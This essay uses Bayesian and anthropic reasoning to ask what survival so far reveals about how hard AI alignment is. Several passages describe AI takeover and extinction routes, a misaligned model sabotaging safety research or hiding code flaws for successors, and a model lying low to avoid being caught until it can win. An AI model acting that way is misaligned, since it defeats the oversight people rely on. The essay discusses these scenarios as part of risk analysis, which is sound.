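# What our survival so far tells us about how hard AI alignment is

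## The question and the tools needed to answer it

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable system that isn't aligned could kill everyone. As of December 2026 that has not happened, and people draw three different lessons from this.

One lesson is that alignment is manageable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, yet rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. (The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the matter.) They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them,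 saw what went wrong and patched it. In a popular version of the argument, Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* says that developers trained models past the amount of computation that was supposed to mark the start of danger, some of them with little safety training, and the ill effects did not arrive.

Other people think the clean record is worthless as evidence, because only survivors can observe it. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas quotes a version of this worry about asteroids and argues against it. According to this argument, if humans could only have evolved during ten million years without an impact, they will see such a stretch in their past whatever the true rate of impacts. On this view, survivors who judge a danger by the catastrophes in their own past will underestimate it. This bias is usually called the anthropic shadow, after Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Anthropic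 Shadow* (2010).

A few people go further and hold that they were bound to survive and will keep surviving. Miller and Turchin's *Quantum Immortality* starts from the claim that if every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality, a person should expect to always find themselves in a branch where they live. Someone who accepts this expects to be alive after dangerous AI arrives, either through extraordinary luck or because the danger was small all along. Miller and Turchin ask whether such a person may bet today that the danger is small. Karlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* likewise extends anthropic reasoning (reasoning about evidence that depends on someone being there to observe it) from the past into the near future.

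### Surviving so far, surviving later, expecting to survive

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because people are answering different questions.

One question is what our survival up to December 2026 shows about how hard AI alignment is. The evidence is the record of the AI systems built so far. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. If that is right, the record covers a lot of AI use but very little time in which AI could have killed everyone.

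Humanity's survival for some years after the arrival of far more capable AI would be different evidence, and nobody has it yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Barnett and colleagues criticize, think the situations before and after that arrival have little in common. Before a certain point, they write, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. After that point it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed", and engineers can only test their ideas before then. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect such a sharp line. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle ground, where people can see problems and correct them.

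If capability grows through many intermediate stages, the record so far is early, weak evidence of the same kind that later survival would provide. But if there is a sharp jump in capability, good behaviour before it may be little evidence of how systems will behave afterwards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made a similar point in its early statement of strategy, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

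The later period may not be far off. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) collects recent forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI that can match an employee of an AI laboratory in 2027. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris sees maybe a 20% chance that misaligned AI makes normal life impossible within a year, counting wars and other collateral damage as well as death. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios quotes the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy as putting the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers doom a lot less likely than nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives 10 to 20% and says any such number is a wild guess.

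Miller and Turchin also ask whether merely expecting to survive, without observing anything, can count now as evidence that the danger is small. In the journal version of their argument, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that someone who believes in both quantum immortality and probable doom has to reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising beliefs on evidence. Accepting or rejecting their argument doesn't settle whether we can learn anything from having survived so far.

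### What it means for alignment to be hard

*The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, gives a narrow working definition of alignment as developers' ability to confidently steer the behaviour of the systems they deploy. It adds that steering gets harder as the systems grow more powerful. Anthropic explains why with an analogy from chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's.

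Alignment difficulty is how much skill, time and luck people need to align AI that is capable of killing everyone. A polite chatbot is at most indirect evidence about how hard that is. The difficulty is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on whether people are hopeful or gloomy, but people assign different probabilities to the possible answers.

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph of those possible answers, which many people in the field now use. Its horizontal scale runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. (P versus NP is the question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check.) Hubinger presents the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He places alignment somewhere between trivial and the steam engine if developers need only train away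 bad behaviour that they can easily detect, and he expects them to manage that. He thinks it "very possible" that the true level is Apollo. He is somewhat sceptical of P versus NP, though he thinks the difficulty could come close to it.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates how far apart the labels are by counting person-years of work. An AI model did most of the estimating, so the figures are rough. Making steam engines safe took some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Mathematicians had put only 3,000 to 6,000 into P versus NP by the time of the essay, without settling it. P versus NP therefore ranks well below Apollo by labour, though it sits above Apollo on the scale. The essay's explanation is that the upper part of the scale measures how far a problem needs a new idea that money and staff cannot supply.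 The essay estimates that alignment has taken 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work so far, and guesses that it is harder than steam engine safety and probably easier than Apollo.

Readers also disagree about what the scale compares. In the comments under *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, some think it measures total effort, while others think it also covers the kind of problems engineers face, such as whether they get a second try. For learning from survival, the unit matters less than the order of the difficulty levels. The calculation depends on how probable survival was at each level.

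Hubinger explains why he keeps Apollo open by dividing the problem in two. He uses "outer alignment" to mean overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and "inner alignment" to mean making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. In late 2025, he judged that the outer problem had not really arisen, because people could still read and understand what models did. He thought the inner problem had arisen, but in forms that were easy to catch, because misaligned models mostly wrote out their bad reasoning.

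At the start of 2024, he had also listed three ways inner alignment could go catastrophically wrong and estimated the probability of each. He gave a 5 to 10% chance that training on large amounts of text would by itself produce a misaligned model. Developers then scaled up that kind of training a great deal, no such model appeared, and he cut the figure to 1 to 5%. He gave 20 to 25% to the danger from training on long real-world tasks, which can reward a model for gathering resources and power. He still considered this the most worrying of the three when he wrote, because developers had hardly begun such training.

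The steam engine essay argues that people might well die even if alignment is fairly easy. It draws a parallel with Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam vehicle in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. The vehicle had no brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed. Something similar could happen with AI if methods that worked on one model fail on a more capable successor and the developers get no chance to tinker. A company could also rush to get ahead of a competitor and skip work that it knew how to do. The essay gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to more capable models.

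Humanity could also survive even if alignment is hard. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) describes four ways humanity might escape destruction by AI, and alignment is only one of them. The others are a scientific barrier that stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban on the research, and oversight good enough to find and disable dangerous systems. Survival is therefore only probabilistic evidence about how hard alignment is, and it takes some arithmetic to work out how strong that evidence is.

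### How evidence moves the odds

The arithmetic is Bayes's theorem, and its most convenient form uses odds. Odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses: odds of 1 to 4 mean that the second is four times as probable as the first, which gives the first a probability of 1 in 5 if there are no other candidates. The rule for revising them is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. In symbols, with H₁ and H₂ for the hypotheses, E for the evidence, and P(E | H₁) for the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true:

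P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = (P(H₁) / P(H₂)) × (P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂))

A woman hears scratching in her kitchen wall. She thinks mice are four times as likely as no mice, so her prior odds on "no mice" are 1 to 4. She baits a trap and leaves it overnight. If there are mice, the trap has a 50% chance of catching one; if there are none, it will certainly be empty. In the morning the trap is empty, which is twice as probable without mice as with them (100% against 50%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and her odds double to 2 to 4, a probability of one in three. The empty trap is evidence against mice, but mice are still more likely. After four empty nights, if any mice had an independent 50% chance of being caught each night, the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Her odds are then 16 to 4, an 80% probability that there are no mice.

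Now suppose she forgot the bait, and no mouse will go near a trap without it. The trap will be empty whether or not there are mice, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 1 to 4 no matter how many nights pass.

The disagreement over survival is largely about how probable our survival was if alignment is easy, relative to how probable it was if alignment is hard. People who find our survival so far reassuring think this ratio is well above 1. Those who dismiss it as evidence think the ratio is exactly 1, since any observer will find that they survived. Believers in quantum immortality want to apply a ratio before the evidence has come in.

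A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In the kitchen example, the hazard rate is 50% a night if there are mice. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, is a hazard rate of about 1% a year.

Exposure is the time during which a danger could have killed people. In the trap example, it is the nights when the trap had bait. Exposure can be much shorter than calendar time.

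An observation selection effect limits what people can observe because of how the observation, or the observer, came about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* introduces the idea with the example of a fishing net. A catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, is no evidence that the pond lacks small fish if small fish slip through the net. Bostrom reserves the term for cases where the filter is that someone has to be alive to have the data.

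The first step is to calculate how probable survival to December 2026 was if alignment is easy and if it is hard, and how much the ratio of those probabilities shifts the odds between the two. The second is to address the objection that nobody can observe their own extinction, which might cancel the result. The third is to check whether the result holds under rival rules for reasoning about one's own existence, and alongside two further facts that some of those rules make relevant, the possible size of the future and the apparent absence of alien civilizations. Many-worlds physics needs separate treatment, as does the attempt to draw conclusions from survival that has not happened yet. The remaining steps are more practical: estimating a hazard rate from years without a catastrophe, looking for better evidence in near misses and direct tests of AI systems, and deciding what to do or how to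 bet given the results.

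## How to compute the update from being alive today

Leave aside for the moment the objection that only survivors can observe the record, and treat being alive in December 2026 as ordinary evidence, like the empty mousetrap. The calculation is then short. Write p for the probability that alignment is hard before taking survival into account. Write s_hard for the probability of having survived if alignment is hard, and s_easy for the same probability if it is easy. Then

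P(hard | survival) = p × s_hard / (p × s_hard + (1 − p) × s_easy)

The update depends only on p and the ratio between the two survival figures. For a given p, survival chances of 80% and 40% produce the same update as chances of 20% and 10%.

### Three cases, starting from even odds

Take someone who thinks alignment is as likely to be hard as easy, and picture 1,000 worlds of each kind.

The first case roughly describes today. Suppose 990 of the hard worlds and 999 of the easy ones survive to December 2026. Hard worlds then make up 990 of the 1,989 survivors, so the probability that alignment is hard falls from 50% to 49.8%.

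In the second case, people have lived for a year alongside AI that could kill everyone. If 700 of the hard worlds and 990 of the easy ones survive that year, the probability that alignment is hard falls to 41%.

The third case is a decade alongside superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If only 50 hard worlds survive, compared with 950 easy ones, the probability that alignment is hard falls to 5%.

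| Situation | Survival if hard | Survival if easy | Likelihood ratio for "easy" | "Hard", starting from 50% | "Hard", starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.01 | 49.8% | 89.9% |
| One year of AI able to kill everyone | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 41% | 86% |
| A decade of superintelligence | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 | 5% | 32% |

All the survival figures are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. But whatever value of s_easy they choose for the first row, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by s_hard, because s_easy is a probability and can't exceed 1. If humanity had a 99% chance of getting this far even with hard alignment, the ratio is at most 1.01, and someone who starts with a 50% credence that alignment is hard can't end below 49.7%.

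The calculation works for any number of difficulty levels. You multiply each level's prior by the chance of survival at that level, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose someone gives 20% to each of the five levels on Olah's scale, and puts the chance of surviving a decade of superintelligence at 99% for trivial, 95% for steam engine, 50% for Apollo, 10% for P versus NP and 2% for impossible. If people survive the decade, the probabilities become about 39% for trivial, 37% for steam engine, 20% for Apollo, 4% for P versus NP and 1% for impossible. Surviving the decade barely helps distinguish trivial from steam engine, because people would probably have survived in either case.

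### Why exposure decides the size

The three cases differ mainly in exposure. Write q for the probability that any AI so far has had the power to kill everyone, and d for the probability that it would have done so in the time available. If q is the same whether alignment is hard or easy, the chance of survival on each hypothesis is

1 − q × d

with a different d for each. Keep the second case's figures, so that d is 30% if alignment is hard and 1% if it is easy. If AI certainly had the power for a year, q is 1 and "hard" falls from 50% to 41%. If q is a half, it falls to 46%. If q is 3%, it falls to 49.8%, the same as in the first case. And if q is zero, it stays at 50%, as it does for the woman whose trap had no bait.

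When q is small, the value of d also matters little. Suppose a pessimist thinks that hard alignment means certain death as soon as AI is capable enough, which puts d at 100%. If q is 3%, our survival should still lower the pessimist's probability that alignment is hard only from 50% to 49.2%.

### Could AI have killed everyone by now?

Nobody has measured q. The closest available measurements are tests of how long a task AI can carry out by itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a horizon of about three and a half minutes for the original GPT-4 and about five hours and twenty minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though the margin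 of error for Opus 4.5 is roughly three to twelve hours. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

These figures are less exact than they look. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time barely changed, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts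 that the results carry over to messy real work at all. He says that, at an 80% success rate, estimates on METR's scale are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's.

A model with a time horizon of about a day completes 27-hour tasks about half the time. A plan to kill everyone would presumably have many stages. If it had ten in a row, each as hard as a 27-hour task, and one failure ruined the whole plan, the model would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An AI that could retry, check its own work or run thousands of copies of itself would do better. But nobody can rehearse killing everyone to check that the plan works, and AI is weakest at tasks where it can't check its answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked models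 to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Ability at tasks is also only one of the things an AI would need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of failure modes, describes a typical route to extinction as a series of steps. A dangerous process has to start, have real effects and spread widely. People then have to fail to stop it, it has to grow into a catastrophe for civilization as a whole, and the survivors have to fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step needs its own evidence, and the last ones are demanding because people live all over the world in very different circumstances. The paper gives no probability. For illustration, if five barriers each had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all five would fail one time in 32, so humanity would have a 97% chance of surviving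 even after a dangerous process began. Barriers that depend on the same infrastructure could fail together, which would make extinction more likely than that.

They also distinguish extinction from two other outcomes, an irreversible collapse of civilization and a permanent loss of human control over the future. People could be alive in both, so being alive today rules out less than it seems to. Someone whose main fear is a gradual loss of control should update even less than the first case suggests.

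AI developers assess some of these links themselves. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) judged the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but not negligible, partly because Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. By April 2026 that reason had weakened. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours or days, and rates the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also holding back an internal model that appeared stronger than any it had released, so public models account for only part of humanity's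 exposure. In September Anthropic repeated the "low" rating for its next models and attributed the earlier increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic is judging its own products, and outsiders have had a limited view. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's own report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. METR had much more access to assess the risk from AI speeding up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,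 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Another problem with using these reports to estimate exposure is that much of the harm Anthropic worries about is delayed. A model might help a later model by hiding a flaw in computer code, or quietly do bad work on safety research. If a model did either in the summer of 2026, everybody would still be alive in December, so survival so far is almost no evidence about harm of this kind.

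None of these assessments includes an estimate of q. A few per cent seems a fair reading of them for the period up to December 2026, which makes the update very small, though it may soon grow. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. If the acceleration continues, 2027 could add more exposure than all the earlier years together.

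### Four explanations of the same survival

Easy alignment is one of at least four possible reasons people are still alive. AI may have been too weak to kill them. People may have restrained it by monitoring it, limiting its access or holding it back from release. Or AI may have been strong enough to kill them, misaligned and unrestrained, and they were lucky.

Picture 100 worlds:

- In 40, AI is too weak.
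- In 20, AI is strong enough and misaligned, but people contain it.
- In 20, AI is strong enough and alignment is easy.
- In the last 20, AI is strong enough and misaligned, and nothing contains it. Sixteen of these worlds die and four get lucky.

The numbers exaggerate the danger so far, to make the effect visible. An observer who learns only that their world has survived can cross out the 16 dead worlds, which leaves 84. "Too weak" goes from 40% to 47.6%, restraint and easy alignment each go from 20% to 23.8%, and luck goes from 4% to 4.8%. All four grow by the same factor, 100/84 (about 1.19), so weak AI is still twice as probable as easy alignment.

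This happens because each of the four explanations, as stated, already includes our survival. Someone who says "we are alive, so alignment must be easy" is treating evidence that supports all four explanations equally as if it supported only one.

Now suppose tests show that AI has become strong enough, which rules out the 40 worlds with weak AI. Of the remaining 60, 44 survive, and alignment is easy in 20 of those. Taking survival into account therefore raises the share of easy alignment from 33% to 45%. Survival is stronger evidence for easy alignment once weak AI can't explain it. But restraint also has a 45% share, and surviving longer won't favor one explanation over the other if restraint keeps working.

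Good restraint makes survival less informative about alignment, because it helps worlds survive even when alignment is hard. Alignment is hard in 40 of those 60 worlds, and 24 of the 40 survive. All the easy worlds survive, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "easy" is 100% to 60%, or about 1.7. Without the 20 contained worlds, only 4 of the remaining 20 hard worlds survive, and the ratio is 5.

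We need other evidence to tell these explanations apart. Capability tests like METR's help show whether AI is too weak. To distinguish easy alignment from restraint, it helps to estimate separately whether a model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed, as Anthropic did in April. We should see few attempts if alignment is easy, but attempts that people catch if restraint explains our survival. Records of incidents and alignment tests are therefore better evidence on this question than survival alone.

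A lack of attempts can also mislead. Anthropic considers the possibility that a misaligned model does nothing suspicious for months after release because it decides that getting caught is too risky. Such a model would look aligned because it was still too weak to win. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, because it would expect to have seen less careful failures first. But it gives the record of those models less weight when assessing Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than between earlier releases.

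Anthropic hasn't settled on a single explanation for the low risk from its own models either. Its 2025 report bases that assessment on several factors: limited capability, no consistent dangerous goals, similarity to earlier models, and imperfect but useful monitoring. Anthropic warns that a serious weakening of any one of them could raise the risk substantially. Because it can inspect its models' training and behaviour, the company has far better evidence than someone who knows only that they are alive, yet it still relies on a combination of weakness, alignment and restraint.

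### What surviving nuclear weapons adds

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is some evidence that people are good at handling dangerous technology and will handle AI too. Suppose a competent humanity had a 90% chance of avoiding nuclear war for this long, and an incompetent one had a 60% chance. If we start from even odds, the probability that humanity is competent rises from 50% to 60%.

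The probability that alignment is hard doesn't change, because how presidents and generals acted in the Cold War has no bearing on how hard the technical problem is.

Competence could still improve the chance of surviving if alignment is hard. Suppose a competent humanity would then survive with a probability of 50%, and an incompetent one with a probability of 20%. Counting eight decades without nuclear war raises the average chance of survival only from 35% to 38%, and even that assumes the same competence helps with both nuclear weapons and AI.

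The skill that has prevented nuclear war probably carries over to AI only in part. A common explanation of the nuclear peace is deterrence, in which leaders hold back because they expect retaliation. Deterrence works on people who want to live, and it relies on weapons whose effects physicists understand well. It doesn't help an engineer tell whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. Some of the political skill may carry over, since rival governments learned to negotiate limits on their arsenals and inspect each other's sites, and AI developers may need a similar agreement to slow down. But a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can find the plants that make them far more easily than they can find a copied file of model weights.

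## Whether it matters that nobody can observe their own extinction

The empty mousetrap was informative because we could have found a mouse in it. Critics say human survival is different because if AI had killed everyone before December 2026, nobody would be around to notice. Anyone who checks whether humanity is still alive will find that it is, however hard alignment may be. The critics argue that a check with only one possible result provides no evidence, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

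Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, make the same point about cosmic disasters. They say that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that disasters capable of sterilizing a planet are extremely rare. Even if disasters sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, all observers would live on the few planets that had been lucky so far and would look back on a long, unbroken past.

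In the earlier example of a decade alongside superintelligence, 50 of 1,000 hard worlds survived and 950 of 1,000 easy ones did. The critics can accept those figures, but they would say that the formula should instead use the chance that people find they have survived, given that there are people to look. That chance is 100% in both kinds of world, so someone who began with a 50% probability that alignment is hard would stay at 50%. The ordinary calculation lowers that probability to 5%.

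### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie came up with the best-known counterexample. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner to execute him, and he survives. He has an excellent reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could never have observed that they hit him. It would be odd for him to dismiss the matter by saying that he would not otherwise be there to wonder about it.

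Suppose fifty marksmen fire at a condemned man, and each one who is trying to hit him misses one time in ten, independently of the others. If all of them are trying, they all miss once in 10⁵⁰ volleys. If they have agreed to spare him, they are certain to miss. Even if he thought beforehand that the chance of such an agreement was one in a million, he should be practically certain of it after surviving.

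The philosopher Elliott Sober defended the objection against this example in *The Design Argument* (2004). He mainly discussed fine-tuning, the observation that the constants of physics seem to have just the values that life needs, which some people take as evidence that somebody designed the universe. Sober answered that nobody could have observed any other values. He accepted that the prisoner likewise can't treat surviving as evidence of a plot, although a bystander can, because the bystander would have been there to see either outcome.

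This is hard to accept once the two of them talk. Suppose the bystander is a reporter, and she and the prisoner tell each other everything they know, so that they agree about the marksmen, the rifles and the result. She concludes that there was a plot. He can follow her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it, yet under Sober's rule he isn't allowed to draw the same conclusion.

The prisoner could also have reasoned in advance, writing down the night before that he would almost certainly die if the marksmen aimed at him and would certainly live if they didn't. Both predictions were sound when he made them, and it's hard to see why he should discard them just because he survived.

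The rule also has no obvious stopping point. Under it, the prisoner takes for granted whatever he needed in order to make his observation. He needed to be alive, but he also needed a working brain, so the bullets had to miss it. If he takes all of that for granted, he has assumed what he was trying to explain.

The fine-tuning argument assumes that the constants never change. In a note to *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), Sober considers constants that could switch from one moment to the next between values that permit life and values that don't, and allows that design would then arguably explain the evidence better than chance. The prisoner's situation looks more like this second case, because he was alive before the volley and it could have killed him. Humanity was also around long before anyone built a capable AI system. People in 2015 could have asked whether they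 would still be here in 2026, and given different answers for easy and hard alignment. So even someone who thinks we learn nothing from living in a universe that permits life can still learn something from having survived since 2015.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, which Toby Crisford posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, uses a starker case. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. He points it at himself, pulls the trigger and survives. The probability that he picked the safer gun is now 99.9% by the ordinary calculation, but still 50% if survival is no evidence.

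A commenter, Jonas Moss, at first defended the 50%. Moss distinguished a bird's-eye view, which takes in every outcome, from a worm's-eye view, which takes in only the outcomes that leave the observer alive. Survivors have the worm's-eye view, so Moss thought they should calculate from it.

Crisford replied by adding a second round. A player who has learned nothing from surviving the first should be indifferent between keeping his gun and switching, so a trivial bribe would get him to switch. But anyone who plans to switch has to fire the dangerous gun once, so he survives both rounds only about one time in 1,000, compared with about half the time for someone who keeps the same gun. An outside observer would therefore bet on the player who keeps his gun.

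Moss largely conceded. On the worm's-eye view, the player treats survival as certain when he estimates his chances but can't do so when he decides what to do next, and Moss called that combination incoherent. Moss was still uncomfortable with pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence. Crisford acknowledged that the bet doesn't prove which probabilities are correct. The bet does show that the 50% estimate is a bad guide to action, and people who ask how dangerous AI is usually want to know what to do about it.

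### The net with large holes

The firing squad example counts against the objection, but the fishing net example seems to support it. Thomas looks more closely at a version in which Sarah's net has six-inch holes. It is natural to think that she learns little about small fish from her catch, because she could not have caught one.

The lesson from a catch of only big fish depends on what the fisher knows about her net. If she has no idea how big the holes are, the catch is some evidence that small fish are rare, because the net might have been fine enough to catch them. If she knows that the holes are six inches wide and that the maker designed the net to catch every fish in this particular pond, the large holes are strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one.

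So the fact that Sarah could not have had a different catch doesn't by itself make her evidence worthless. In the original story it's worthless because the size of the holes has nothing to do with which fish live in the pond. But the existence of people today clearly does have something to do with how dangerous the past was, since a more dangerous past was less likely to leave anyone alive. In that respect, survivors are more like Sarah with the specially designed net.

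### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković and colleagues state the objection mathematically. They consider a disaster that might happen in a given period and, if it does, might kill everyone. Their example is a supervolcano like Toba in Indonesia, whose eruption 74,000 years ago may have cut the human population to about 1,000. P is the chance of such an eruption over a million years, and Q is the chance that humanity survives one.

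They set P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Picture 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them there is no eruption, and everyone lives. The other 500 have an eruption, which people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. In general, the share is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator counts planets that had an eruption and came through it. The denominator counts all the planets that still have people.

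Half of all the planets had an eruption, but only one in eleven of the inhabited ones did. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability, 1/2, is 5.5 times the 1/11 that people would estimate from their own past, and they call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. Dividing P by the share above gives its formula, (1 − P + PQ) / Q. With Q still at 0.1, the ratio rises to 9.9 for an eruption with a 1% chance. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they put no trust in estimates drawn from the past for disasters that nobody could survive.

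The figure of 5.5 comes from Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), an article about whether Earth's history is unusual. He explains the bias as an asymmetry between past and future. People can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow, but they can't expect to find traces of one from yesterday, because it would have prevented them from existing.

Physicists have relied on the kind of inference that this would undermine. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have hit the Earth and the Moon at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record should not reassure us. One feared accident is vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches,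 so nobody could find such an event in their past.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence free of this bias. For some dangers, they could use other planets. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and people on Earth could have lived to see it if another planet had. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, which nobody would see coming, so they used the date when the Earth formed instead.

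Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if vacuum decay were common, most regions of space would not last long, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. If τ is the average time before decay reaches a region, the chance that the region lasts for a time t is e^(−t/τ). They took an estimate of when habitable planets form, weighted each date by this chance, and calculated what fraction of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% would. If it were about 1.1 billion years, 0.1% would. They concluded that such disasters happen at most about once in a billion years.

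The physicist Adrian Kent thought this was a mistake for most kinds of disaster. He points out in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that an asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough to produce observers is the same whether it formed early or late, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about how often they strike. Vacuum decay is different because it would also stop planets from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes, and use the formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

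Neither paper was mainly about technology. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit doesn't in general cover disasters that people cause, and Ćirković and colleagues say that we can usually learn little about those from deep history. Others have extended the idea to human activity. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues that a sterilizing catastrophe may be long overdue, held off only by luck, and that surprisingly small human actions could set it off. He calls this "anthropic fragility". If the shadow is real, we could be in great danger even though no such catastrophe has happened so far.

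### Why the two effects cancel

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors tend to have quiet pasts, but it doesn't follow that survivors should correct for this. Crisford's post shows why with an imaginary planet where catastrophes kill nobody, but each one may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. If the sky has a 10% chance of staying blue each time, the arithmetic is the same as before, and planets with a blue sky have had unusually few catastrophes. But someone on such a planet who has a full list of past catastrophes can estimate the rate from the list alone, without considering the colour of the sky.

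Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, claims more generally that this kind of reasoning applies to anything that has gone through a selection process, whether or not it is an observer. Anyone who wants to treat extinction differently from a green sky therefore has to explain what is special about observers.

Thomas works through the comparison in small steps, starting with a man called Jacob who flips a coin many times to find out how biased it is. If 40% of the flips are heads, Jacob should be confident that the chance of heads is close to 40%.

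Suppose Jacob's dog, Gemma, is also watching the coin. Each time she sees heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but she stays silent throughout the run. Silence is more likely if there are few heads, so it would be evidence about the coin's bias if Jacob hadn't been counting. But he has counted k heads, so if q is the chance that Gemma stays quiet when she sees heads, the chance of silence is qᵏ whatever the bias. This factor is the same on every hypothesis, so it cancels, and her silence gives him no further evidence about the bias.

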